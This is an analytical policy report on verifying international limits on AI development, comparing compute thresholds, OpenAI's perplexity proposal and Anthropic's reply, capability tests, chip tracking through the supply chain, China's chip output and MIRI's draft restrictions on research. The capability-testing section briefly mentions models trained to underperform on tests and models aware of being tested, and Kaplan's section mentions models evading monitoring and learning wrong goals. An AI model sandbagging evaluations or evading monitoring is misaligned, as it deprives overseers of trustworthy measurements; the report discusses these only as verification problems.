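| 10^25 FLOP | Al Ramiah and colleagues: ban above this. Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre: licences begin | GPT-4 was probably the first model to pass it |
| 10^26 FLOP | None | Most Claude models released in 2026 are below it |
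| 10^27 FLOP | Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre: ban above this | |

The proposals have similar designs, but the highest ban threshold is a thousand times the lowest. MIRI would supervise runs from 10^22 FLOP and ban them at 10^24. Miotti and colleagues, like Aguirre, would supervise runs from 10^25 FLOP and ban them at 10^27. In each proposal, an authority would decide case by case on runs between the two thresholds.

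Much of the disagreement is about how to act when nobody knows where danger begins. MIRI set its figure low because of this uncertainty. Scher and colleagues also expect methods and data to improve before any agreement takes effect, which would make a model trained at 10^24 FLOP more capable, possibly much more. A ban at 10^27 disrupts the industry less and would be easier for governments to accept, but it leaves far more to the licensing authority's judgement. Miotti has proposed both kinds of limit. The 2023 draft treaty would have outlawed GPT-4, while the 2025 proposal would let developers train much larger models under licence.

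Frontier developers seldom publish their training compute, but Anthropic recently gave an upper bound. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that most Claude models released this year used less than 10^26 FLOP. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) adds that some of these models advanced the frontier, and that outside estimates had been much too high. A government that relied on such estimates could misjudge which training runs exceeded a limit, so there is good reason to have inspectors inside the data centre.

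Most of these Claude models therefore used less than a tenth of the compute that the two highest bans would allow. Amodei says AI already speeds up its own development. If models of this size can do that, a ban at 10^27 FLOP is set too high to prevent it, and preventing it would depend on which licences the authority refuses between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP.

### Why a fixed compute line has to fall

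If better methods and data make training *g* times more efficient each year, a run that needs *C* FLOP today will need only *C*/*g*^*t* after *t* years to produce an equally capable model. A compute threshold meant to cover the same capability therefore has to fall at the same rate. Scher and colleagues use a threefold yearly gain. At that rate, a ban at 10^24 FLOP would have to drop to about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and 4 × 10^21 after five. It would pass 10^22, the level at which MIRI's proposed monitoring now begins, after a little over four years.

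Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured where gains in training efficiency come from. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training data. They trained small models on different combinations of the two and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a hundred thousand times less than the threshold for MIRI's ban, so the split may be different at the frontier. But if data matters anywhere near that much there, and a treaty restricted research on network design but not work on data, the capability achievable within its compute limit would still rise quickly.

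The compute threshold cannot keep falling, however. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that as it drops, more actors become able to break the agreement and enforcement gets harder. They call the level at which a measure stops working its "enforcement breaking point". If *C*min is the lowest threshold that inspectors can enforce and efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year, a limit that starts at *C* can hold capability constant for log(*C*/*C*min) / log(*g*) years. For a limit that starts at 10^24 and can fall to 10^22, that is 4.2 years if better methods triple efficiency every year, and more than 11 years if they raise it by 50% a year.

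### The speed of a cluster

A threshold can apply to a cluster's speed in FLOP/s instead of the total operations in a training run, and MIRI's draft uses both kinds. Its hardware threshold is 16 H100-equivalents, or two standard servers. At 40 per cent of peak speed, these would take about 18 days to perform 10^22 operations, so the hardware threshold roughly matches the level at which monitoring of training begins.

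Computing speed is the simplest proxy for an inspector to check. The inspector can calculate it from the number of chips and their specifications, without access to anybody's code or data. The inspector can also check it before the owner has trained anything, and unlike compute totals for training runs, it covers inference as well as training.

But a cluster's speed is a poor guide to what it has produced. An owner with half as many chips can do the same training in twice the time, and hardware that serves customers during the day can train a model at night. A chip's speed also depends on the precision of the numbers it handles. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so if a treaty doesn't specify the precision, its parties could disagree about a cluster's speed by a factor of two. Some rules use total processing performance, a measure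 that adjusts for precision. A speed threshold works best for deciding which sites to watch, with a separate rule for what may happen there.

### Perplexity and OpenAI's proposal

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate perplexity with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model gets the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next token. The evaluator records the probability that the model gives to each correct token in a long text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each, and averages the results:

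log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*1 + ln *p*2 + … + ln *p*N)

Here *N* is the number of tokens. Researchers also call the score pretraining loss, and lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50 per cent would score 0.69.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a shared measure for developers. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that modern AI mostly relies on intelligence that comes from one simple process: training a system to predict (or, equivalently, to compress) a very large amount of data. On this view, new and surprising abilities come mainly from better compression. A limit on perplexity would then apply however a developer achieved a given perplexity, even if AI did most of the research.

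A limit on the score has an advantage over a cap on compute because it would apply at the same point even if a developer found a way to reach that score with a tenth of the computation. Inspectors could also follow the score during a training run and stop the run as the score approached the limit, which they cannot do with a test of the finished model.

OpenAI published scores for its own models to support the proposal. The scores run from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), so the typical probability a model gave to the correct token rose from about 37 per cent to more than 45 per cent. Over the same range, models went from fluent conversation to expert-level work in cybersecurity and results on open problems in mathematics.

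Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at scores between about 0.70 and 0.68, where the typical probability is about 50 per cent, but says he does not know what they will be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, replied that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score (quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Inspectors can therefore use a perplexity limit to detect when a model reaches a score that no earlier model has reached, but not to determine whether a model with that score is dangerous.

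The decline has sped up. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI's score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year since. A fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would take about four and a half years at the old rate and about eight months at the new one. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027.

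Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would cross each limit only after reaching a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's tools for reading a model's written reasoning. He gives no level or date for the first limit.

Comparing scores between companies requires adjusting for how each company's software splits text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's software produces more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the score per token. If two equally good models read the same passage and the negative logarithms add up to 100 for each, a model that splits the passage into 100 tokens scores 1.00, while one that splits it into 130 scores 0.77. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is not hard,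 and they are right, since an evaluator can average over characters instead of tokens.

Rivals would find it harder to agree on which text to use. OpenAI measured its models on material from its own codebase, which a foreign inspector could hardly ask to see. Newer models also train more on code than older ones did. A treaty would need text that no party had trained on, perhaps text written after the training run had ended.

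### Kaplan's reply for Anthropic

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered within two weeks in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool and publishes Anthropic's own curve, but finds three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

The main drawback is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Kaplan compares OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Faisal gives the figures:

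| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A cap on loss at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a minimum for a model's capability but not a maximum. Mowshowitz likewise reads OpenAI's chart as showing that the score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that nearly all of the company's progress in that period therefore came from post-training.

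Kaplan also thinks loss would be easy to game. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he argues that developers could, at almost no cost, change their training so that the loss gets worse while the model stays just as strong. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text, however capable it is. Davidmanheim replies that most other plausible measures are easier to game than this one, though he agrees that a developer set on sabotaging its own score could do it trivially. An international limit has to be designed on the assumption that some developers will do this.

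*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that perplexity does not always give the better score to the more accurate of two models, because it rewards confidence as well as accuracy.

Finally, Kaplan objects that a cap on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of teaching models to pursue the wrong goals. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this kind of training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica notes that a company could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. A badly designed limit might therefore make the most dangerous part of development grow fastest.

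Ivanov's study roughly estimates how much progress a perplexity cap would fail to prevent, using 19 reasoning models with public weights released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best models with public weights. A cap would therefore allow at least about half of the progress to continue, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 per cent. Ivanov is not sure that this holds for the leading companies, especially if a cap made post-training the only way forward. Halving the pace would still be a large effect, and a perplexity cap could stay at the same level for longer than a compute cap before it needed lowering.

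On the evidence so far, Kaplan is right that a limit cannot rely on perplexity alone. Pachocki's proposal also mentions "other measurements", but he has not yet named them. Kaplan names three: the capability of the fully trained model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He would have outside auditors inside each company check the results. This approach would catch much more than perplexity does, but two rival governments would have to give each other's inspectors much closer access to their most valuable models.

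### Testing what models can do

Capability tests come closest to measuring what a treaty is meant to limit. An inspector gives the finished model a set of tasks and scores the results. Tests for a particular danger can be very direct. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes simulations in which novices try to carry out the key steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. The difference in their success rates shows how much the model helps. Such a study gives a government the information it most wants, but it takes time and has to be repeated for every danger.

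Ordinary benchmarks are much cheaper, but they stop distinguishing between models once scores approach the maximum. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam from 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent, GPT-4 86.4 per cent and GPT-4.1 90.2 per cent, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93 per cent. A treaty limit of 95 per cent on this exam would therefore never restrict any model, however capable.

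An index built from many benchmarks stays useful longer than a single benchmark, because its maintainers can add harder tests once models reach top scores on the old ones, but it is still imprecise. In a dataset published with *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the research group Epoch AI scores Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4. The best models gain about 16.6 points a year on this index, so the range covers about five months of progress. Two governments with the same results could disagree in good faith about whether a model had crossed the limit.

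A developer under a cap could also act in bad faith by testing its model without its best tools or training it to do badly on the tasks in question. Pachocki expects future models to become more aware of when someone is testing them, which may also make the results less reliable. So a low score is only weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, although a high score is strong evidence that it has one. A treaty could use tests to tighten a compute limit when a permitted model turned out to be dangerous, but using a low score to justify a run above the limit would be much riskier.

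### Limiting the rate of progress

A treaty could also limit how quickly capability rises, either by capping the yearly increase in one of the other proxies or by requiring a waiting period like the one Amodei proposes. This suits Amodei's purpose but not MIRI's, because any permitted rate above zero eventually leads to superintelligence.

A yearly allowance needs a scale on which a point means the same amount of progress at every level, and no such scale exists. Epoch AI finds that progress on its index sped up by 90 per cent in April 2024. Progress on METR's measure, which tracks how long a task models can complete, sped up by 40 per cent in October 2024. OpenAI's perplexity scores fell slowly throughout that period and only dropped sharply in 2026. A limit based on perplexity would not have captured the rise of reasoning models, which showed clearly on Epoch's index.

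Progress also comes in bursts. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers an ordinary explanation for the sudden drop in OpenAI's scores: the company failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, solved the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, a strict yearly allowance would have penalized OpenAI for catching up, while an allowance that let companies save unused progress would have permitted the whole jump. Letting companies save progress would be dangerous near the capability level a treaty is meant to keep developers away from.

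To verify a waiting period, the inspector would need the date training ended and records of which model the company's researchers and AI agents used afterwards. To judge whether AI was speeding up research overall, the inspector would need to see more. METR tried to judge this at Anthropic, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company let the evaluators publish their main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence was also ambiguous. Anthropic had invited METR, which has no AI products to sell, and an inspector sent by a rival government would probably see less.

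Zach Stein-Perlman, a commenter on Davidmanheim's post, objects to any scheme that only restricts which models developers may create, because unused methods would accumulate, as they could under Plan A. He would prefer to slow AI by capping the computing power that companies may use, which would also slow the experiments that produce new methods. An inspector could check compliance with the cap without testing a model or judging the pace of research, provided that governments knew where the chips were.

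## Counting and controlling the chips

Any cap on computing power assumes that governments know where the chips are. Chips can't be copied the way a model's weights can, and they are expensive and wear out. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2025, and AI chips probably last three to six years, by Epoch AI's estimate. If a government loses track of some chips, the problem shrinks as those chips wear out, provided no more go missing.

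### From lithography machine to data centre

Chipmaking starts with lithography, in which a machine uses light to print circuits onto a silicon wafer. The most advanced chips depend on extreme-ultraviolet machines, which only ASML makes. Inspectors could record where each machine goes and check that it stays there, so they would know which factories can make leading chips. Halting sales would work slowly, because the machines already installed would keep running. It also wouldn't stop everyone from making advanced chips. US export controls keep the best machines out of China, but SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, still makes 7-nanometre chips, a few generations behind the best, according to Epoch AI. It uses older equipment, which has to print fine patterns in several passes.

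TSMC makes the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, and has about 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced ones. Scher and colleagues think that only two or three of its plants can run the process behind most AI chips. Inspectors there could count the dies of each design and record who bought them. The four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12 per cent of the world's most advanced logic in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Much of the rest went into phones, computers and networking equipment, so a treaty would have to halt particular designs instead of closing whole plants. A customer's name is also weak evidence of where the dies end up. In 2024 Huawei evaded US controls by buying about $500 million of TSMC's wafers through a shell company.

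An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory dies that sit beside the logic and supply it with data. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all of it. Inspectors could count the stacks and record the buyers, and a halt in supply would harm few industries other than AI. All three firms have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) forecasts that the shortage will last through 2027, so a halt would quickly affect most buyers, except those who had anticipated it and stockpiled. Chinese firms stockpiled roughly 13 million stacks before US controls on this memory took effect, and Huawei has been building chips from them since. A treaty that takes months to negotiate would encourage similar stockpiling, so the first declarations should cover stored components as well as finished chips.

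TSMC then joins logic and memory in a single package. The four big designers used more than 90 per cent of the world's capacity for this kind of packaging in 2025. Packaging is probably the best stage to give each chip an identity and the least disruptive stage to stop production, because it is where the parts become a working AI chip and few other products go through it.

Other companies build the chips into servers and ship them to data centres. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 but that only about 16 million were running, assuming a three-month delay between sale and use. A record that ended when chips left the factory would therefore leave millions of them untracked at a time, during the period when they are easiest to divert.

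### How MIRI's draft would bring chips under control

MIRI's draft would register the chips that already exist and follow new ones from the factory. It covers any set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power, whether they share a building or work together over a network. Once the agreement took effect, each state would have to do the following:

- Within 120 days, find all such clusters, move them into declared sites, and submit a register of their locations, types, quantities, serial numbers and network connections.
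- Update the register at least every 90 days.
- Give at least 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, wait for approval, and let inspectors watch the move.
- Keep broken chips on the register until inspectors certify their destruction, so that nobody can write off a chip and repair it later.

Owners would keep their chips. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could mostly stay where they are. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 would move to larger sites, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments could offer to buy the chips or subsidise the electricity, and the United States could use its power to take private property in return for compensation. To find undeclared chips, officials would compare the register with several years of sales records from chip designers and server makers.

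The 120-day deadline looks ambitious. Scher and colleagues expect authorities to locate the large data centres within days or weeks, but moving the smaller clusters might require new buildings. They consider a staged alternative, in which states would declare sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. This would suit a new inspectorate, but it would give the owners of small clusters more time to hide them. That is a real drawback under MIRI's low ceiling, because 1,000 H100s at 40 per cent of peak speed can complete a prohibited run of 10^24 FLOP in about a month.

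Tracking of new chips would begin when factories make the memory and logic, and continue through packaging, assembly and sale until installation. If inspectors could not track production at a factory, the factory would have to stop making AI chips until they could. The executive council could also cap yearly production, so that no country built up a stock large enough for a quick breakout.

Under the draft, parties could normally sell AI chips to one another, but they would need the consent of both the United States and China to sell chipmaking equipment. Sales of chips or equipment to non-parties would be refused by default. Scher and colleagues worry most about a country that joins, builds a chip industry and then leaves, because its factories would keep producing for many years.

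Monitoring factories has some precedent. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let inspectors monitor the gates of former missile plants for 13 years, weighing vehicles and sometimes x-raying them. Chips are harder to monitor because weighing a lorry doesn't show what the chips inside it do. An expert can recognise an AI chip by examining it for large high-bandwidth memory and circuits that multiply matrices.

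TSMC's location in Taiwan is also a diplomatic problem, since China claims Taiwan as its territory. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that measures like these would be enough to control new chips, since the parties could always halt production if tracking failed. They expect that no one could secretly build a factory for frontier AI chips in the next few years, because it would be too large and complex. But they assess only technical feasibility, not commercial or legal obstacles, and they don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's work.

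### The chips that already exist

Tracking at the factory doesn't cover chips that customers already have. Koopmanschap and Barten put the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips, using figures from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which traces 15.7 million of them to particular companies. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners as a group and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten describe these figures as numbers of chips, but the unit is probably H100-equivalents, because the total matches Epoch AI's estimate of H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025.

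The stock has grown a lot since then. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, which would more than double the total within a year. If the share not traced to any company is still 22 per cent, it now comes to almost 10 million H100-equivalents.

Most of the untraced chips are probably in ordinary use. Epoch AI works from company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports, and its "Other" category covers customers outside the largest groups. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further research could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A government that could demand sales records should be able to trace more.

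They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. But the bound holds only if the known owners are honest. A state planning a secret project could use chips that Epoch AI has already assigned to a well-known company, because identifying a chip's owner doesn't establish where the chip is. Epoch AI had identified the sites of only about 15 per cent of the stock, or roughly 3 million chips. Nor does identifying the owner establish who uses the chip, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware from cloud companies.

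Even a small share of chips could be dangerous if it escaped monitoring, because the danger depends on the number of chips. A million H100-equivalents running at 40 per cent of peak speed could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP, the highest threshold for a ban in any of the proposals, in about a month. One per cent of them could complete a run at MIRI's ceiling in three days. For this reason, Scher and colleagues reject the argument that states can ignore old chips because new ones will soon outnumber them.

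Most of the stock of chips should be easy to declare, because five companies' records would cover it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Most of the work would go into counting the rest, especially in China, where outsiders have little to check a declaration against. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) maps more than 1,000 Chinese data centres and reports that published estimates of the country's total capacity differ by a factor of 15.

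### How much China can make for itself

The plan to watch chip factories depends on their number staying small, and China is the most likely source of new ones. Epoch AI has estimated how much computing power Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could produce by 2030. Huawei's main constraint for now is memory. The stockpile of foreign memory will probably run out this year, and Chinese manufacturers are only beginning to produce high-bandwidth memory in volume.

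| Scenario | Huawei's yearly output (H100-equivalents) | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, memory from all sources | 880,000 | Under 4 per cent |
| 2028, Chinese-made memory only | Just under 1 million | About 1 per cent |
| 2028, adding ten times as much smuggled memory | About 11 million | About 11 per cent |
| 2030, optimistic growth in Chinese memory | 12–18 million | 12–18 per cent of Nvidia's 2028 output |

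Epoch AI considers the smuggling scenario implausibly large because the memory would cost more than $40 billion. Its forecasts also use theoretical speed, and Huawei's less mature software probably widens the gap in actual performance. Concentration therefore looks likely to last through 2028 and perhaps until 2030, if measured by China's share of world output.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows the same gap. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted cooling units in satellite images, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and estimated which Huawei chips would have filled them. Their estimate is 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Only two of the other Chinese sites they reviewed are likely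 to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Their 90 per cent confidence interval, 36,000 to 141,000, is narrow enough to compare two countries but much too wide to check a register of serial numbers.

China's 7 per cent share is more than enough to break a limit, though it may be a serious handicap in a race. At 40 per cent of peak speed, Horinger could complete a run at MIRI's ceiling in under nine hours, and one at 10^27 FLOP in about a year. Huawei's software would probably make both take longer. On the optimistic forecast, by 2030 Huawei could produce more than half as much computing power in a year as the whole world had at the end of 2025. China's small share gives the United States an advantage in negotiations, but doesn't make the limit any safer if China refuses to join.

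Software is another obstacle. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's is still years behind Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's chips. Even so, Chinese-made chips have begun to run popular models and are used for some training, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* asks whether that is technically plausible.

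DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips at a site in Inner Mongolia (Hart 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). Each chip is about half as fast as an H100, so the site would have roughly as much computing power as Horinger has now. It would use half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year.

Huawei has shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because demand in China exceeds supply (Shilov 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). For now, a country that refused to join an agreement could not simply turn to Huawei when Nvidia stopped selling to it.

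### What would weaken a limit first

The limit would fail from the start if China stayed out, because China makes its own chips. If it joined and admitted inspectors, they would have a manageable number of extra factories to inspect: SMIC for logic chips, two memory makers, and the packaging plants. The more immediate problem would then be chips that had already left the official supply chain.

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The range is wide because smugglers avoid keeping the records that trackers rely on. These chips come on top of Epoch AI's figure of 1.12 million for Chinese ownership, which excludes smuggled chips. Owners would be reluctant to declare chips whose purchase had broken American law. The draft's compensation schemes might persuade some to come forward, though an agreement would probably also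 have to promise not to punish them. The Chinese government could do a lot to find the remaining chips, but the United States would have to trust that it was really trying.

Training spread over many sites would probably be the next weakness. Chips that train a model together have to exchange large amounts of data, so developers put them in one building. If new methods needed less communication, several small clusters could do the work of one large one. MIRI's draft counts clusters that work together as one, but an inspector who visited a single site might see only a lawful number of chips. The draft would therefore restrict research on methods that reduce communication. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect these methods to make any compute threshold harder to maintain, but neither paper measures how close the methods are to working at the scale of a prohibited run.

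Better training methods make small clusters more dangerous even if nobody links them together. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, the most the draft would leave unmonitored, would need two years to perform 10^24 FLOP, assuming 8-bit numbers and half of peak speed. If methods became three times as efficient each year, after three years the same chips could train an equally capable model in 27 days. Small clusters are less of a threat to a ban at 10^27 FLOP, because 16 H100s would need 2,000 years to reach it today. At the same rate of progress, they would take a little over six years to threaten the higher ban as much as they threaten the lower one now, but the higher ban would permit much more capable models in the meantime.

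Consumer chips, such as the graphics cards in gaming computers, would probably become a problem last. They are slower, and training a large model on them would take many more chips and much better methods for connecting them. But they would be the hardest to control. Koopmanschap and Barten leave them out of their analysis. MIRI's threshold would cover a large enough collection of them, but Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. They would rather restrict research, so that home computers never become powerful enough to matter.

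### Export controls and a shared supply chain

The United States already restricts what China can buy at several steps in this supply chain. Its aim is to stay ahead, and by that standard the controls have worked. Epoch AI says they have made Huawei's progress slower, harder and more expensive. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues for keeping the controls. It calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029.

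A verified limit works best when every country buys its chips from a few factories that all the parties can watch, but export controls give China a strong reason to build its own. Hart reports that Chinese buyers now avoid American chips even when they could get a licence, and that China plans to invest $532 billion in computing over five years. The controls also create a market for smuggled chips. These are much worse for a treaty than legal ones, because Nvidia has a record of every H200 it sells but nobody has a reliable record of the smuggled H100s.

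The United States still has reasons to limit chip sales to China. Three million H200s would be more than three times Huawei's output this year, and China would keep them if talks failed. Having fewer chips in China would also mean fewer to find and a slower breakout. Export controls make a future agreement harder to verify, but they reduce what a violator could do in the meantime.

Renting chips may be a partial solution. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Chinese companies will use foreign cloud computing equal to about a million H100s this year and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That is already more than Huawei will produce in 2026. The chips stay in another country's data centres, where the owner can count them and cut off access. But ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government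 cannot know how China uses its computing power unless providers have to identify their customers. China would also be wary of relying on hardware that a rival could switch off.

MIRI's draft would make that reliance permanent. The United States could veto any sale of chipmaking equipment to China, and the research restrictions would cover advances in AI chip manufacturing and more efficient chip designs. China would gain fairly free access to foreign chips, but it would have to stop catching up in an industry it is spending heavily to build. It will probably have more to give up as its factories improve. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training, when they can get them, for at least the next few years. During that time, the United States can still offer access to those chips in return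 for inspections.

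## Limiting expertise and research

MIRI's draft also restricts research, because better methods would let developers do more with the same compute, even if inspectors tracked every chip. Scher and colleagues call this controversial and normally a bad idea, but they fear sudden gains in efficiency as well as steady ones. The transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress, and inspectors might get little warning of another such gain. A different approach to AI could also need far less hardware. They think much remains to be discovered, because people learn from far less data than today's models do.

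Controls on chips slow research somewhat, because researchers test ideas by training small models. But a member of MIRI's team, citing early research, reports that developers made about two-thirds of recent innovations with less computing power than 16 H100s, a level the draft leaves unmonitored. The chip rules would probably cover more than the remaining third, because developers usually need much more hardware to confirm that an idea works at full scale.

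### What the draft would ban, and who would decide

Article VIII restricts research that would "materially advance" the world towards superintelligence or undermine verification. It lists four kinds:

- better ways to train general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its capability or greatly reduce the compute it needs
- methods for spreading training across unmonitored sites or evading the compute thresholds
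- advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips, which would also make a data centre easier to hide because it would use less electricity

Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

A division of the treaty's technical body, with a representative from each party, would classify restricted research as either "controlled", which could continue under monitoring, or "banned", which would have to stop. Parties also could not fund, host, teach or publish banned research. These rules are meant to cover cases where a company in one country hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. Each government would have to stop the part that happened on its territory.

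The technical body could move these boundaries as the science changed. In an emergency, its director-general could move them immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it. The director-general could therefore ban a dangerous new method within a day, but either the United States or China could end the ban after 30 days by vetoing its approval.

### How inspectors would check

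Each state would set up or empower an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, explain the rules to them and penalise violations. The agency would also run a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries. If someone working on a medical model found a way to train any model with a tenth of the compute, they would use this channel instead of publishing the method.

American and Chinese officials could interview people who had done restricted research or now did closely related work, and the researcher's own government could supervise the interview. The officials could also track where these people worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations, such as former AI developers. The US nuclear regulator already keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial power plant.

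Inspectors could also look for signs of banned research in training code. If runs large enough to need approval were limited to techniques on an approved list, an unfamiliar method in the code would be evidence of banned research. The list would also make it hard for a violator to test a new method at scale on monitored chips.

Article X protects people who report violations. It cancels any non-disclosure agreement that would silence them, provides confidential reporting channels, and has states offer asylum to them and their families. The drafters also considered paying informants, but thought some governments might see this as paying citizens to betray their country.

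Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge interviews and whistleblower programmes likely to be effective, partly because they have strong precedents. But these methods would work better against large projects than small ones. Employment records would show if fifty leading researchers left their jobs within a few months with no new employer, but would reveal little about someone who kept their job and secretly worked for the state. An interview would help little if that state had ordered the violation and its official was in the room. Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary computers, working on an alternative to today's AI methods, would be harder to notice.

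### How many people have the expertise

Scher and colleagues give rough estimates of how many people a research ban might have to cover:

| Group | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds |
| Technical staff of the top AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main chip and hardware companies | 1 million |
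| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

They reached 5,000 by counting the 2,708 contributors named in the papers and announcements for six major models, then nearly doubling that number to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that do not publish enough detail. Most of these people probably could not lead a frontier project. David Luan, then head of Amazon's research lab for general AI, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a giant computing budget. The MIRI team member guesses that without the top 500 researchers, frontier methods would advance at about a third of their current pace. If these guesses are roughly right, inspectors could slow research a lot by keeping track of a few hundred people, but they would not stop it.

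The leading organisations are also concentrated in two countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. Stanford HAI also reports that in March 2026 six companies were in the top tier of the Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by people's votes. Four were American (Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI) and two were Chinese (Alibaba and DeepSeek), so an agreement between the two governments would cover all six.

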